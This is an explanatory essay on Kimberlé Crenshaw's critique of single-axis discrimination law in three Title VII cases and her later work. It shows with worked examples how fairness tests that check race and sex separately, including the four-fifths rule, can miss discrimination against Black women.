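# Crenshaw's critique of single-axis discrimination law and what it means for algorithmic fairness metrics

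## Discrimination law and group fairness metrics: the basics

Intersectionality is the analysis of how systems such as racism and sexism combine to produce positions that neither explains alone. Kimberlé Crenshaw, an American legal scholar, introduced the term in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (1989), an article on US discrimination law. She argued that courts analysed discrimination one category at a time, an approach she called the single-axis framework, and so failed Black women whose treatment could not be explained by race or sex alone. Black feminists had described the problem earlier. In 1977 the Combahee River Collective, a Boston group, wrote of racial, sexual, heterosexual and class oppression as "interlocking" systems that together shaped Black women's lives.

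Computer scientists who work on algorithmic fairness later ran into a similar problem. They design tests for whether a system that scores job applicants, borrowers or defendants treats groups differently, but most of the standard tests also compare groups on one attribute at a time.

### What Title VII forbids

The three court cases at the centre of Crenshaw's article arose under Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that deals with employment. Title VII applies to employers with fifteen or more employees, as well as to employment agencies and unions. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), a federal agency, enforces it. Section 703(a) makes it unlawful to refuse to hire, to dismiss or otherwise to discriminate against any individual because of "such individual's race, color, religion, sex, or national origin" (EEOC, *Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964*).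 These five characteristics are the statute's protected attributes. People who share one value of a protected attribute, such as women or Black employees, form what lawyers call a protected class.

The phrase is slightly misleading, because the statute lists characteristics and everyone has a race and a sex. A white man can sue under Title VII, just as a Black woman can. The statute joins the five characteristics with "or" and does not specify whether a plaintiff may combine two of them. The first of Crenshaw's cases depended on this question.

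A claim under Title VII can take two forms. The first, disparate treatment, is intentional discrimination, where the employer treats someone worse because of a protected attribute. An employer who instructs a program to reject women commits disparate treatment. Under the current text, it is enough that race or sex was "a motivating factor", even if other factors also played a part.

Disparate impact is discrimination shown by a practice's unequal effects, without proof of intent. The Supreme Court established the theory in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The company required a high-school diploma and passing scores on general tests for its better jobs. These requirements excluded Black workers at a much higher rate, and the company could not show that they were closely related to the work. The Court held them unlawful regardless of the company's intent.

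Congress wrote disparate impact theory into Title VII in 1991, as section 703(k). The plaintiff must first identify a particular employment practice and show that it causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt. The sequence was much the same when Crenshaw wrote. If the elements of a decision process cannot be separated for analysis, a court may treat the whole process as one practice. This probably helps a plaintiff challenging a scoring model with hundreds of inputs.

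Most disputes over hiring software are likely to concern disparate impact, since a program can produce unequal results that nobody planned. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, argues that a program that scores résumés must meet the same long-standing test as any other screening device, which is whether it measures what the job requires.

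The evidence in a disparate impact case is largely statistical, so much depends on whose statistics the court will admit. Crenshaw identified two issues: whether the impact is statistically significant and how the court defines the protected group. The definition affects significance because a narrower group contains fewer people, which makes it harder to show that a gap is more than chance.

### Representing a class

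In a class action, one or a few named plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. The "class" is that group, for example all women who worked at a certain plant over a certain period. It is usually much smaller than a protected class.

A judge must certify the class before the case can go forward as a class action. Federal procedure sets four basic conditions for certification. The class must be too large for all its members to join the suit individually, and their claims must raise common questions. The named plaintiff's claim must be typical of theirs, and she must be able to protect their interests fairly and adequately.

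The adequacy condition matters most for Crenshaw's argument because it concerns conflicts of interest. A judge who thinks a plaintiff's complaint puts her in conflict with some of the people she wants to represent can refuse to let her represent them. She can then sue only on behalf of a smaller group or herself, and she may lose the use of statistics about the larger group. Crenshaw found that courts had refused on such grounds to let Black women represent all women in some cases and all Black employees in others.

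### Testing an algorithm

Suppose 300 people apply for a job, a program scores them, and the employer interviews those who score above a cutoff. A group fairness metric measures how much a statistic of such decisions, or of the errors in them, differs between groups. In the invented figures below, an "able" applicant is one who would actually do the job well.

| | Applicants | Able | Selected | Selected and able |
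| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Men | 200 | 100 | 100 | 80 |
| Women | 100 | 50 | 36 | 30 |

The simplest statistic is the selection rate, the share of a group that receives the favourable decision:

selection rate of G = number selected in G ÷ number of applicants in G

For men this is 100 ÷ 200 = 0.50, and for women 36 ÷ 100 = 0.36. Statistical parity is the requirement that selection rates be equal, or nearly equal, across groups:

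P(selected | G) ≈ P(selected | G′) for all groups G and G′

The gap here is 0.50 − 0.36 = 0.14, so the program fails unless the auditor tolerates a very wide margin. An advantage of statistical parity is that an auditor needs only the decisions and each applicant's group. But Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* that a system's owner can sometimes improve its score on this metric by making predictions known to be wrong. The employer in the example could reach exact parity by rejecting another 28 men, all of them able, which would not help any women.

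Equal error rates are a different requirement, which takes account of who deserved the favourable decision. There are two kinds of error:

false positive rate = selected but not able ÷ all who are not able

false negative rate = able but rejected ÷ all who are able

The false positive rate is 20 ÷ 100 = 0.20 for men and 6 ÷ 50 = 0.12 for women. The false negative rate is 20 ÷ 100 = 0.20 for men and 20 ÷ 50 = 0.40 for women. A suitable woman is therefore twice as likely as a suitable man to be denied an interview, while an unsuitable man is more likely than an unsuitable woman to get one.

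Whether false positives or false negatives do the harm depends on what "positive" means. In the best-known dispute over such a system, it meant a prediction that a defendant would reoffend. The system was COMPAS, a program US courts have used to estimate that risk. The news organisation ProPublica examined it in 2016 and, as Kong (2022) recounts in *Are “Intersectionally Fair” AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?*, found that it falsely labelled Black defendants as future criminals about twice as often as white defendants. The opposite mistake, a low-risk label for someone who went on to reoffend, was more common for white defendants.

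Unlike selection rates, error rates require the auditor to know whether the tool was right about each person. Himmelreich and colleagues note that establishing this is typically costly. In hiring it may be impossible, because nobody observes how a rejected applicant would have performed. This is one practical reason to test hiring tools by their selection rates.

The last of the standard requirements, calibration, concerns the score itself, before anyone applies a cutoff. A score is calibrated if it means what it purports to mean in every group:

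P(able | score = s, G) = s for every score s and every group G

Suppose 40 of the men and 20 of the women received a score of 0.7, and 28 of those men and 16 of those women are able. The score is right for the men, since 28 ÷ 40 = 0.70, but too low for the women, since 16 ÷ 20 = 0.80.

A system can be perfectly calibrated and still have very unequal error rates. For example, a program might give every defendant a risk score of either 0.8 or 0.2 and flag those with 0.8. In group A, which has 100 defendants, 50 people score 0.8 and 40 of them reoffend; the other 50 score 0.2 and 10 of them reoffend. In group B, also with 100 defendants, 20 people score 0.8 and 16 of them reoffend; the other 80 score 0.2 and 16 of them reoffend. The scores match the actual reoffending rates in both groups. Yet the program wrongly flags 10 of the 50 people in A who do not reoffend (20%), against 4 of 68 in B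 (6%), and it misses 20% of reoffenders in A against 50% in B. The error rates differ because the groups' underlying reoffending rates differ, at 50% and 32%. Conflicts between calibration and equal error rates are common when underlying rates differ, and the auditor has to decide which requirement matters more.

Himmelreich and colleagues put many of these definitions into one form. If m(G) is the system's performance on group G, m(·) its performance on everyone together, and ε a small tolerance, the system counts as fair when

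|m(G) − m(·)| < ε for every group G

The statistic m can be accuracy, a false positive rate or, in the hiring example, the selection rate. The overall selection rate in that example is 136 ÷ 300 = 0.453. The men's rate differs from it by 0.047 and the women's by 0.093, so with a tolerance of 0.05 the men pass and the women fail. The overall rate is closer to the men's because men are two thirds of the applicants, and in general, comparing a group with the overall average partly means comparing it with the largest group.

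### The four-fifths rule

Regulators had been comparing selection rates long before computer scientists took an interest. In 1978 the EEOC and other federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which tell employers how to check and defend their hiring tests. The statistic they use is the impact ratio:

impact ratio of G = selection rate of G ÷ highest selection rate of any group

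The four-fifths rule treats an impact ratio below 0.8 as a sign of adverse impact. In the hiring example, the women's ratio is 0.36 ÷ 0.50 = 0.72, which is below the threshold. It would have been exactly 0.8 if the program had selected 40 women instead of 36. The ratio can be low even when the difference between selection rates is small. An employer who selects 4% of men and 2% of women has a gap of two percentage points but an impact ratio of 0.5.

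The rule's official standing is now in doubt. In June 2026 the Justice Department issued an opinion that the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines are unconstitutional, on the ground that they pressured employers to discriminate by race. The opinion covers the Uniform Guidelines by name but lacks the force of law, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's client note *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). The EEOC has since moved to rescind its interpretive part of the Guidelines, and by October the rescission had gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Section 703(k) remains in force because an agency cannot repeal a statute. Private plaintiffs and state agencies can still bring disparate impact claims, according to National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026). Employers would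 lose an approved method of showing that a test is job related if the rescission took effect.

Whatever happens to the rule in Washington, it has already had a second career in computer science. Kong describes how the computer scientist James Foulds and colleagues took it as a reference point for a fairness metric of their own, one of the fairness metrics for combinations of attributes. The underlying idea is to require that the ratio between any two groups stay within fixed bounds, which Himmelreich and colleagues write as

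e^(−ε) ≤ m(G) ÷ m(G′) ≤ e^ε for all groups G and G′

When ε = 0, the groups must have identical rates, and a larger ε allows more inequality. The four-fifths rule corresponds to e^(−ε) = 0.8, which gives ε ≈ 0.22. The hiring program, with a ratio of 0.72, has ε ≈ 0.33 and fails the rule.

The formula keeps the rule's arithmetic but omits most of the legal procedure. In a lawsuit, a low impact ratio doesn't settle the case, and an employer with a ratio of 0.72 can still win by proving that the test is job related and necessary. In the technical version, the ratio is itself the definition of fairness. The law also limits how an employer can fix a low ratio. A programmer who sees 0.72 might lower the cutoff for women until 40 of them pass. But if the program counts as an employment-related test, section 703(l) forbids an employer from adjusting scores or using different cutoffs on the basis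 of race, color, religion, sex or national origin.

Mathematically, G can stand for any group, including an intersectional subgroup such as Black women, meaning people who share values of two or more protected attributes. In practice, Kong reports, critics have found that group fairness measures consider only a single attribute. An auditor would make one table for sex, like the one above, and another for race, and Black women would be counted in both tables but have no row of their own. The courts that Crenshaw criticised had handled Black women's claims in much the same way, examining one attribute at a time.

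## Crenshaw's argument against the single-axis framework

Crenshaw called her survey of the three Title VII cases cursory and said she could not claim to know the circumstances behind them. She was interested in how judges interpreted the women's claims.

### DeGraffenreid v General Motors

In January 1974, during a recession, General Motors (GM) laid off more than 2,000 of the 8,561 workers at its St. Louis assembly plant. Its agreement with the union required it to lay off the most recent hires first, so it laid off those hired after May 24, 1968. Every Black woman in production lost her job. Five of them sued GM and the union on behalf of Black women.

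According to the Eighth Circuit's 1977 ruling on the women's appeal, *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis*, GM kept women off the assembly line until 1970, except where it could send them home after nine hours without disrupting production. GM blamed state laws that limited women's working hours and barred them from working around moving machinery. Some women worked in the cushion room, which made seats and upholstery, but none were Black. Before 1970 the plant employed one Black woman, a janitor. It hired 6 Black women in 1970, 11 in 1971, none in 1972 and 137 in 1973.

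Emma DeGraffenreid first applied to GM in 1968. GM hired her in June 1973 and laid her off seven months later. She said she would have applied in 1965 if GM had not discriminated, and with a 1965 start date she would have kept her job. The seniority rule for layoffs took no account of race or sex, but the plaintiffs argued that it continued the effects of GM's earlier discrimination.

The trial judge refused to consider the claim in that form. The women could sue for race discrimination, sex discrimination or either in the alternative, "but not a combination of both". The judge held that the seniority system could not be perpetuating past sex discrimination, because GM had hired women before the Civil Rights Act. The judge wanted to merge the race claim with *Mosley*, another suit over race discrimination at GM, but the women objected that theirs was not purely a race claim. The judge replied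 that Congress had not meant to give Black women "greater standing" than a Black man, and warned of new protected classes "governed only by the mathematical principles of permutation and combination". When the judge in *Mosley* declined to take the claim, the trial court dismissed the whole action. The *Mosley* plaintiffs later won part of their case, but Crenshaw notes that the seniority system was never at issue there.

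For Crenshaw, the ruling showed that courts defined sex discrimination by white women's experience. GM had hired white women before 1964, and the court treated this as enough to defeat a sex discrimination claim by Black women, whom GM had not hired in that period.

Crenshaw's article cites only the trial judge's opinion. The Eighth Circuit did "not subscribe entirely" to its reasoning, but the women still lost their Title VII claims. The Supreme Court had just ruled that Title VII protects a neutral seniority system even if it perpetuates discrimination from before the Act, and any complaint about GM's later hiring had come too late. Black men or white women in the same position would have lost for the same reasons, so a right to combine race and sex claims would not have changed the Title VII result. The appeals court sent the race discrimination claim back for reconsideration. The trial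 opinion is good evidence of how a judge could reason about Black women, which is how Crenshaw used it, but weaker evidence that this reasoning kept the plaintiffs from getting their jobs back.

### Moore v Hughes Helicopter

Tommie Moore worked for Hughes Helicopters, a manufacturer in Culver City, California. She alleged that the company discriminated by race and sex when it chose supervisors and filled its best-paid craft jobs, which were labor grades 15 to 20 on a scale of 20. The core of her case was statistical. Crenshaw reports the percentages in a footnote, and the Ninth Circuit's *Moore v. Hughes Helicopters, Inc., a Div. of Summa Corp* (1983) gives the head counts behind them:

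| | White men | White women | Black men | Black women | All employees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supervisors, January 1976 | 43 (76.8%) | 1 (1.8%) | 5 (8.9%) | 0 | 56 |
| Supervisors, June 1979 | 64 (70.3%) | 3 (3.3%) | 10 (10.9%) | 2 (2.2%) | 91 |
| Grades 15–20, September 1976 | 209 (85.3%) | 0 | 8 (3.3%) | 0 | 245 |
| Grades 15–20, June 1979 | 339 (77.9%) | 6 (1.4%) | 35 (8.0%) | 0 | 435 |

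(The rows do not add up to the totals because there is no column for employees who were neither Black nor white.)

Moore wanted to represent all the women and all the Black employees in her bargaining unit, but the trial court let her represent only the Black women. She had complained to the EEOC as a Black woman and never simply as a woman, and the court thought this raised serious doubts about whether she could represent white women. She had also indicated in her deposition that she did not think Hughes discriminated against Black men in choosing supervisors.

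The Ninth Circuit upheld the decision, with some justification. A class action can bind people who never appear in court. If Moore had represented white women and lost, they might have been unable to sue for themselves, so the court wanted more than their shared sex as a reason to let her represent them.

Crenshaw objected that courts did not apply the same caution to white women. A white woman who alleges discrimination "against females" may be no better placed to represent all women than Moore was. Her complaint looks more inclusive only because she has no reason to mention her race, which played no part in her disadvantage. Judges therefore treat her claim as the standard sex discrimination claim and the Black woman's as a hybrid. As a result, a practice that harms all women can still put Black women at odds with white women in court because it harms Black women more.

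The ruling also required Moore to prove disparate impact from statistics on Black women alone. She could not use the figures for all Black employees, or those for all women, who held 6 of the 91 supervisory jobs and 8 of the 435 craft jobs in 1979.

There were too few Black women to prove much about promotion to supervisor. They made up 4.9% of the bargaining unit on average, so a proportionate share of the 91 supervisor positions would have been four or five, and they held two. The court noted that promoting only two more Black women would have produced the expected proportion, and it declined to find a disparate impact.

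In the craft jobs, however, the gap was large even for a small group. At 4.9%, about 21 of the 435 employees in the top grades would have been Black women, and there were none. But the court would compare only Black women who were qualified for the work, and it found that Moore had not shown there were any. It cited figures for Los Angeles in which Black women held 0.2% of comparable jobs. At that rate, the expected number among the 435 employees would be less than one.

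Crenshaw mainly blames the size of the sample. For the craft jobs, the court's choice of comparison probably hurt the case more, and it might have hurt a case based on all women too. The comparison is also questionable because discrimination by other employers may explain why Black women held so few skilled jobs in Los Angeles.

### Payne v Travenol

Travenol Laboratories made intravenous solutions at a plant in Cleveland, Mississippi. According to the Fifth Circuit (1982), it employed no Black workers until the Navy's affirmative action office prodded it to in 1964 or 1965. On the assembly line, assemblers filled, capped and inspected bottles, while material handlers kept supplies moving and earned considerably more. Neither job required special skills. Until 1968, Travenol had the state employment service send it only women for assembler jobs and only men for material handler jobs. The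 staff above the assembly line was almost exclusively white until 1974.

Two Black women and a Black man sued Travenol in 1972 on behalf of Black employees and applicants. The man withdrew for religious reasons, and the women added a claim of sex discrimination. The judge then removed Black men from the class. At trial the women proved both race and sex discrimination, and the court ordered Travenol to give class members the seniority they had lost to discrimination. (Crenshaw says they also won back pay, but the decree on appeal left that for later proceedings.) Black men were excluded from the remedy, even though the court had found extensive race discrimination at the plant.

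The Fifth Circuit agreed that the two groups had a conflict of interest. The women wanted to prove that Travenol favoured men for the better-paid job, and success would come at the men's expense. The court accepted that Black men had no legal interest in continuing sex discrimination, but held that they were entitled to a representative with undivided loyalty. It added that courts "should not lightly reject" a Black woman's claim to represent all Black people and all women. She could in principle represent both if an employer favoured white men over everyone else. The dissenting judge thought the trial had settled the question, because the women's lawyers had already proved discrimination against Black men.

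The conflict over material handlers' jobs was real but narrow. Black men and women had the same complaint about the nearly all-white jobs above the line. The usual solution, as the Fifth Circuit acknowledged, is to divide a class into subclasses. But no male plaintiff remained to lead a subclass of Black men, and the trial judge had refused to notify them that one of them needed to come forward.

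*Payne* was a better result than *Moore*, because the women won and could use statistics about race discrimination across the plant. But Crenshaw argued that they still had to choose. They could either complain of sex discrimination and risk losing the right to represent Black men, or keep quiet about it and represent Black men too. Given this choice, she was not surprised that many Black people saw talk of Black women's specific interests as divisive.

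### The argument in steps

Crenshaw does not set out her argument formally, but it can be put as follows:

1. Courts define race and sex discrimination by what happens to people who are otherwise privileged. The model victim of sex discrimination is a white woman, and the model victim of race discrimination is a Black man, especially a middle-class one.
2. Black women therefore have protection only to the extent that their experience matches one of these models.
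3. Some of what happens to Black women matches neither.
4. So some of their injuries give rise to no claim, and others give rise only to a weakened one.

In *DeGraffenreid*, the court did not allow Black women to bring a claim as Black women. Khiara Bridges points out in *Intersectionality*, a textbook chapter, that by this logic an employer could hire Black men and white women but refuse every Black woman, and Black women would have no recourse. The courts in *Moore* and *Payne* accepted that Black women could sue as a class, but their rulings weakened the claims. Moore could no longer use most of her evidence, and the *Payne* plaintiffs could no longer represent some of the people they had sued for.

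Crenshaw anticipated the objection that she would have complained whatever the courts did. She criticised the *DeGraffenreid* court for treating Black women as the same as white women, and the other courts for treating them as different from white women or Black men. Bridges sums up the courts' view of Black women as "too distinct, yet not distinct enough".

Crenshaw answers that the contradiction depends on assuming that discrimination against Black women always takes the same form. She compares discrimination to traffic at an intersection, where cars from any one of four directions, or sometimes from all of them, can cause an accident. Similarly, a Black woman may suffer an injury that any woman would have suffered, or one that no white woman would. GM's hiring of white women did not show that it treated Black women fairly, but this does not mean that a Black woman passed over for promotion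 at Hughes had nothing in common with the white women there. Black women's treatment can both differ from white women's and overlap with it, and a court has to look at the facts to find out which matters.

Crenshaw then lists four ways in which Black women can experience discrimination. She gives no examples in that passage, but her cases and the rest of the article supply some:

- **In ways similar to white women.** As a law student, Crenshaw went with a Black male classmate to a prestigious men's club where a Black friend was a member. They expected trouble over race. Instead, the friend told her she would have to use the back door because she was female.
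- **In ways similar to Black men.** Until the mid-1960s, Travenol employed no Black workers of either sex.
- **As double discrimination, the combined effect of practices that discriminate by race and practices that discriminate by sex.** Once Travenol did hire Black women, sex kept them out of the material handlers' jobs and race kept them out of most jobs above the line.
- **As Black women, in a way that is not the sum of race and sex discrimination.** Some state courts instructed juries that Black women, unlike white women, were not presumed to be chaste. In rape cases this left Black women without even the limited protection that the law gave white women. White women did not face the racist assumption of promiscuity, and Black men did not face the sexist expectation of chastity.

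It is often hard to tell which of these has occurred. The cushion room at GM employed white women but no Black women. This was ordinary race discrimination if GM also kept Black men out of the room, but discrimination against Black women specifically if it let them in. The facts in the appeals court's opinion are not enough to show which happened, and a worker applying from outside the plant would have known even less.

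### How well the premises hold up

The trial judge in *DeGraffenreid* worried that combined claims would lead to an endless supply of protected classes. The judge did little to develop the point, but it can be made into a serious objection. If plaintiffs could combine five races, two sexes, five religions and ten national origins, there would be 500 groups, and an employer with 1,000 workers would have an average of two people in each. Some of these groups would do badly by chance, which could be enough to prompt a disparate impact claim. If a perfectly fair employer has a 5% chance of showing a suspicious gap for any one group, it has a 64% chance of showing at least one such gap across 20 independent groups. A lawyer who could choose the group after seeing the data would therefore often find a gap to sue over.

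This is a good reason to be careful with statistics about combined groups, but a poor reason to dismiss *DeGraffenreid*, where the plaintiffs complained about a specific history and did not need to search for a group that fitted the data. Nor does it excuse an employer who deliberately turns Black women away. Small numbers also make it harder for plaintiffs to prove their claims, as Moore discovered, so courts would be unlikely to face many successful ones. The judge also feared that Black women would have greater standing than Black men, but this seems mistaken, because a Black man could combine race and sex on the same terms.

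Crenshaw responds indirectly to the worry about numbers by pointing out in a footnote that white men already bring combined claims. In a typical "reverse discrimination" suit, a white man complains that an employer has favoured women and minorities. If he had to argue race and sex separately, he would fail as the *DeGraffenreid* plaintiffs did. He could not prove race discrimination, because white women did not suffer it, or sex discrimination, because Black men did not. Yet Crenshaw found no case in which a court rejected such a claim on the ground that Congress did not intend to protect combined classes. She attributes this to judges treating white men as the norm and so not noticing that "white man" is a combination too.

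This parallel is a strong reply to the idea that combined claims are unusual. It works best when an employer gives preference to women and to minorities, so that white men are the only group left out. It does not cover every reverse discrimination case. If an employer openly prefers Black applicants, for example, a white man or a white woman can bring a simple race claim.

A more serious problem for her second premise is that some courts had already ruled the other way. Crenshaw acknowledges this in a footnote citing *Jefferies v Harris County Community Action Association* (1980), in which the Fifth Circuit held that Title VII protects Black women. The *DeGraffenreid* approach was one position among several when she wrote, and later cases and statutes have moved further from it. She responded that even sympathetic courts thought Black women's claims raised issues that "standard" sex discrimination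 claims do not. *Jefferies*, for example, treated Black women as a subclass of women, defined by sex plus a further characteristic. This supports the first premise, that white women's experience sets the standard, but it does not establish the second as a general claim, because by 1989 Black women had some protection in their own right, depending on the court.

### The "but for" standard and the basement

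Crenshaw also criticised the view of discrimination that she thought lay behind these rulings. On this view, employers' decisions would be fair if race and sex did not interfere with them, so the law only has to remove that interference. To find it, courts apply the but-for test, asking whether the employer would have treated the person differently if one attribute had been different.

The test works for someone with a single disadvantage. Suppose a company promotes only white men. A white woman can say that she would have been promoted but for her sex. A Black woman at the same company cannot say this, because a Black man would not have been promoted either. She also cannot say it about her race, because a white woman would have been passed over too. She faces two barriers, and on a strict reading of the test, the company can point to each one to deny that the other kept her from being promoted.

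Crenshaw illustrates her argument with a basement that holds everyone disadvantaged by race, sex, class, sexual preference, age or physical ability. They stand on each other's shoulders, with people who have every disadvantage at the bottom and those who have only one at the top, their heads touching the ceiling. The people in the room above, who have no disadvantages, cut a hatch and admit anyone who can say that "but for" the ceiling, they would be in the upper room too. In practice, only those at the top of the stack can climb through. Everyone else stays below unless they can somehow pull themselves into one of the groups the hatch was made for.

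Single-axis discrimination law improves some people's position, but it leaves the advantages of the most privileged and the ranking among disadvantaged people unchanged. Crenshaw called this a top-down approach. It makes white women the model for sex discrimination and the most privileged Black people the model for race discrimination, because each group is disadvantaged by only one factor.

Crenshaw's basement analogy fits some of the three cases better than others. In 1965, GM might have hired a white woman for the cushion room and a Black man for the line, so Emma DeGraffenreid could have passed the but-for test on both race and sex. She lost at trial because the judge looked at whether GM hired women in general, rather than at how it would have treated her. The but-for test is most harmful where an employer also excludes white women and Black men. Title VII's current "motivating factor"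 standard eases that problem in cases of intentional discrimination.

### Why another category would not be enough

Two important passages in Crenshaw's paper show that she is not proposing to recognise Black women as a protected class, though that is the obvious remedy for *DeGraffenreid*.

Crenshaw extends her analogy of an accident at an intersection. She compares courts that grant relief only if Black women are shown to be specifically recognised as a class to a doctor at the scene who will treat the victim only if medical insurance recognises the injury. She compares courts that require Black women to base their claims on race or on sex to people who will not call an ambulance until they know which driver was responsible. Sometimes the skid marks show only that both cars hit the victim at once. Then nobody is held responsible, nobody treats the victim, and the drivers drive away.

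The judge in *DeGraffenreid* insisted that the women claim discrimination based on race or sex, rather than a combination of the two, and also observed that no earlier decision had made Black women "a special class". Recognizing Black women as a protected class would have removed the second obstacle for these plaintiffs, but courts would still check each claim against a list of recognized classes before granting relief. A later plaintiff might be an older or disabled Black woman whose experience of discrimination did not match that of Black women in general, and she would have to make the same argument again.

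In the other passage, near the start of the article, Crenshaw writes that the exclusion of Black women cannot be solved by including them "within an already established analytical structure". She argues that the framework itself has to change because the intersectional experience is "greater than the sum of racism and sexism". She is writing about feminist theory and antiracist politics as well as law, but the point applies to a court that adds Black women as a new category and keeps its existing idea of discrimination, because people would still have to fit into recognised categories.

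Crenshaw thought the *DeGraffenreid* court was wrong to refuse to recognize Black women as a distinct class, but she also objected to making such recognition a condition of help.

Crenshaw proposed starting instead with the people at the bottom of the basement. In employment cases, courts would let them represent everyone an employer discriminates against, so that workers could challenge the whole system together. She thought workers might then see more to gain from changing the hierarchy than from guarding their own places in it. She also wanted feminist and antiracist movements to focus on people's "life chances", regardless of the source of their difficulties.

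This works better as a political programme than as a legal rule. Title VII prohibits discrimination "because of" particular characteristics, so a court cannot ignore the source of an injury altogether. Crenshaw's case that the existing tests leave people out is much more developed than her account of what should replace them. She does not explain what a plaintiff should have to prove instead, or what a judge should do about a real conflict like the one over material handlers' jobs.

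### *Mapping the Margins*

Two years later, in *Mapping the Margins*, Crenshaw (1991) extended the analysis beyond employment to violence against women of color. She distinguished structural, political and representational intersectionality.

Structural intersectionality concerns how a woman's position affects what happens to her and whether reforms reach her. Crenshaw visited battered women's shelters in Los Angeles and found that violence was often only the most immediate of the residents' problems. One shelter provider reported that nearly 85% of her clients went back to violent relationships, largely because they could not find jobs or housing.

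Her most detailed example is immigration law. A person who came to the United States to marry a citizen or permanent resident had to stay married for two years before applying for permanent status, and both spouses had to apply. Many women stayed with violent husbands because they feared deportation. In 1990 Congress created a waiver for battered spouses, who could support their applications with statements from police, doctors, psychologists or social service agencies. But a woman who spoke little English and had no privacy on the telephone might be unable to reach any of them. Although all battered spouses were formally eligible for the waiver, the women least able to use it were the most likely to be women of color.

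Nobody had to intend this result, which Crenshaw describes as a new burden interacting with "preexisting vulnerabilities". In *DeGraffenreid*, by contrast, the plaintiffs accused an identifiable employer of refusing to hire them. Here the harm came from a general rule, a husband's violence and the lack of accessible services, and recognising immigrant women of color as a class would not by itself have provided a translator.

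Political intersectionality is the position of women whose interests are divided between movements that each leave them out. Crenshaw's example is Anita Hill, a Black woman who accused Clarence Thomas, a Black Supreme Court nominee, of sexual harassment. Feminists presented the dispute through the history of rape, while Thomas and his supporters presented it through the history of lynching. Neither version could describe Hill's position as a Black woman. The 1989 article gives the older example of Sojourner Truth, who had been enslaved. When she rose to speak at a women's rights conference in 1851, many white women wanted to stop her because they feared she would shift attention from women's suffrage to emancipation.

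Representational intersectionality concerns how a culture depicts women of color, and how people arguing over those depictions can ignore the women themselves. Crenshaw discusses the obscenity prosecutions of the rap group 2 Live Crew, whose lyrics were violently misogynistic. Some of the group's opponents invoked the harm to Black women, but she thought they had little interest in Black women's lives. Some of its defenders appealed to Black cultural tradition, and she thought they were in effect asking Black women to put up with misogyny for the sake of the community.

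In *Mapping the Margins*, Crenshaw also rejected the argument that because race and gender are social constructions, people should stop organising around them. She distinguished the power to put people into a category from the power to make that category matter. In *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896), the Supreme Court case that upheld racial segregation on trains, Homer Plessy disputed both his classification as Black and the rule that Black and white passengers must sit apart. Crenshaw thought the treatment of Black people had generally been a more serious problem than their classification.

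Crenshaw wanted to keep groups such as "women" and "Black people" but to think of them as coalitions. Black men and Black women share some interests but not others, as do straight and gay people of color. Members can object when the group treats the experience of a few as the experience of all, without having to leave it.

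## How a system can pass separate tests for race and sex and still fail Black women

A group's selection rate is an average of its subgroups' rates, weighted by size. The rate for women, for example, combines the rates for white women and Black women. A program can therefore turn away most Black women while the overall rates for women and for Black applicants both stay above the four-fifths threshold.

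### An example with 1,000 applicants

Suppose a program screens 1,000 applicants and selects some of them for interview:

| | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White men | 400 | 200 | 0.50 |
| White women | 400 | 200 | 0.50 |
| Black men | 100 | 60 | 0.60 |
| Black women | 100 | 25 | 0.25 |

The program selected 260 of 500 men (0.52) and 225 of 500 women (0.45), so the women's impact ratio is 0.45 ÷ 0.52 = 0.87. It selected 400 of 800 white applicants (0.50) and 85 of 200 Black applicants (0.425), a ratio of 0.85. Both ratios are above 0.8, so the program passes the separate tests for sex and race. But it selected Black women at only 0.42 times the rate of Black men, the subgroup with the highest rate, and at half the rate of white applicants of either sex. If it had selected Black women at the same rate as white applicants, another 25 would have had interviews.

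The program would have failed on race if an auditor had instead required each group's selection rate to be within 0.05 of the overall rate of 0.485, since the Black rate is 0.06 below it. But the auditor would still not know that the problem was confined to Black women.

No one could work this out from the two sets of totals, either. They would be the same if the program had selected no Black women, 85 Black men, 225 white women and 175 white men. They would also be the same if it had selected 85 Black women, no Black men, 140 white women and 260 white men. Even a reader who knows the size of every subgroup can conclude only that Black women's selection rate was between 0 and 0.85.

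*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested how thirteen language models screen résumés and reports the race gap and the gender gap in separate tables. Only GPT-3.5-turbo significantly favoured men (by 1.92 percentage points), and it was also the only model that favoured white candidates. But if a model favours both women and Black candidates on average, those two averages don't show whether it treats Black men better or worse than white men.

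### Dilution and compensation

Two mechanisms produce the passes in the example. One is dilution, in which a harm to Black women alone shrinks in the women's average according to their share of women:

women's rate = 0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.45

Black women's rate is 0.25 lower than white women's. Because Black women are only a fifth of the women, this lowers the women's average by 0.05. They are half of the Black applicants, so the same shortfall lowers the Black average by 0.125.

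A test for sex can miss even the total exclusion of Black women, because it averages their selection rate with that of other women. If the program selected no Black women and everyone else at a rate of 0.50, the women's rate would be 0.40 and their impact ratio exactly 0.80, which passes the four-fifths test. In general, when everyone else is selected at the same rate, excluding a subgroup that makes up a share w of its group gives that group an impact ratio of 1 − w. The test for sex therefore cannot detect the exclusion of Black women if they are a fifth or less of the women who apply. In this example, a test for race would detect it, because the Black applicants' ratio would be 0.50.

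The other mechanism is compensation, in which another subgroup's good treatment offsets the harm. If Black men's rate is set to 0.50, the same as for white applicants, and nothing else changes, the sex ratio rises to 0.45 ÷ 0.50 = 0.90 and the program still passes on sex. But the Black rate falls to 0.375 and the race ratio to 0.75, so the program fails on race, even though it treats Black women exactly as before. The original program therefore passed the race test only because it favoured Black men, whereas dilution alone was enough for it to pass the sex test.

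An employer with the failing program could fix its race ratio by selecting five more Black men and no more Black women. This works only up to a point, because favouring Black men also raises the selection rate for men overall. In this pool, the program passes both tests as long as Black men's selection rate is between 0.55 and about 0.81, and fails the sex test above that.

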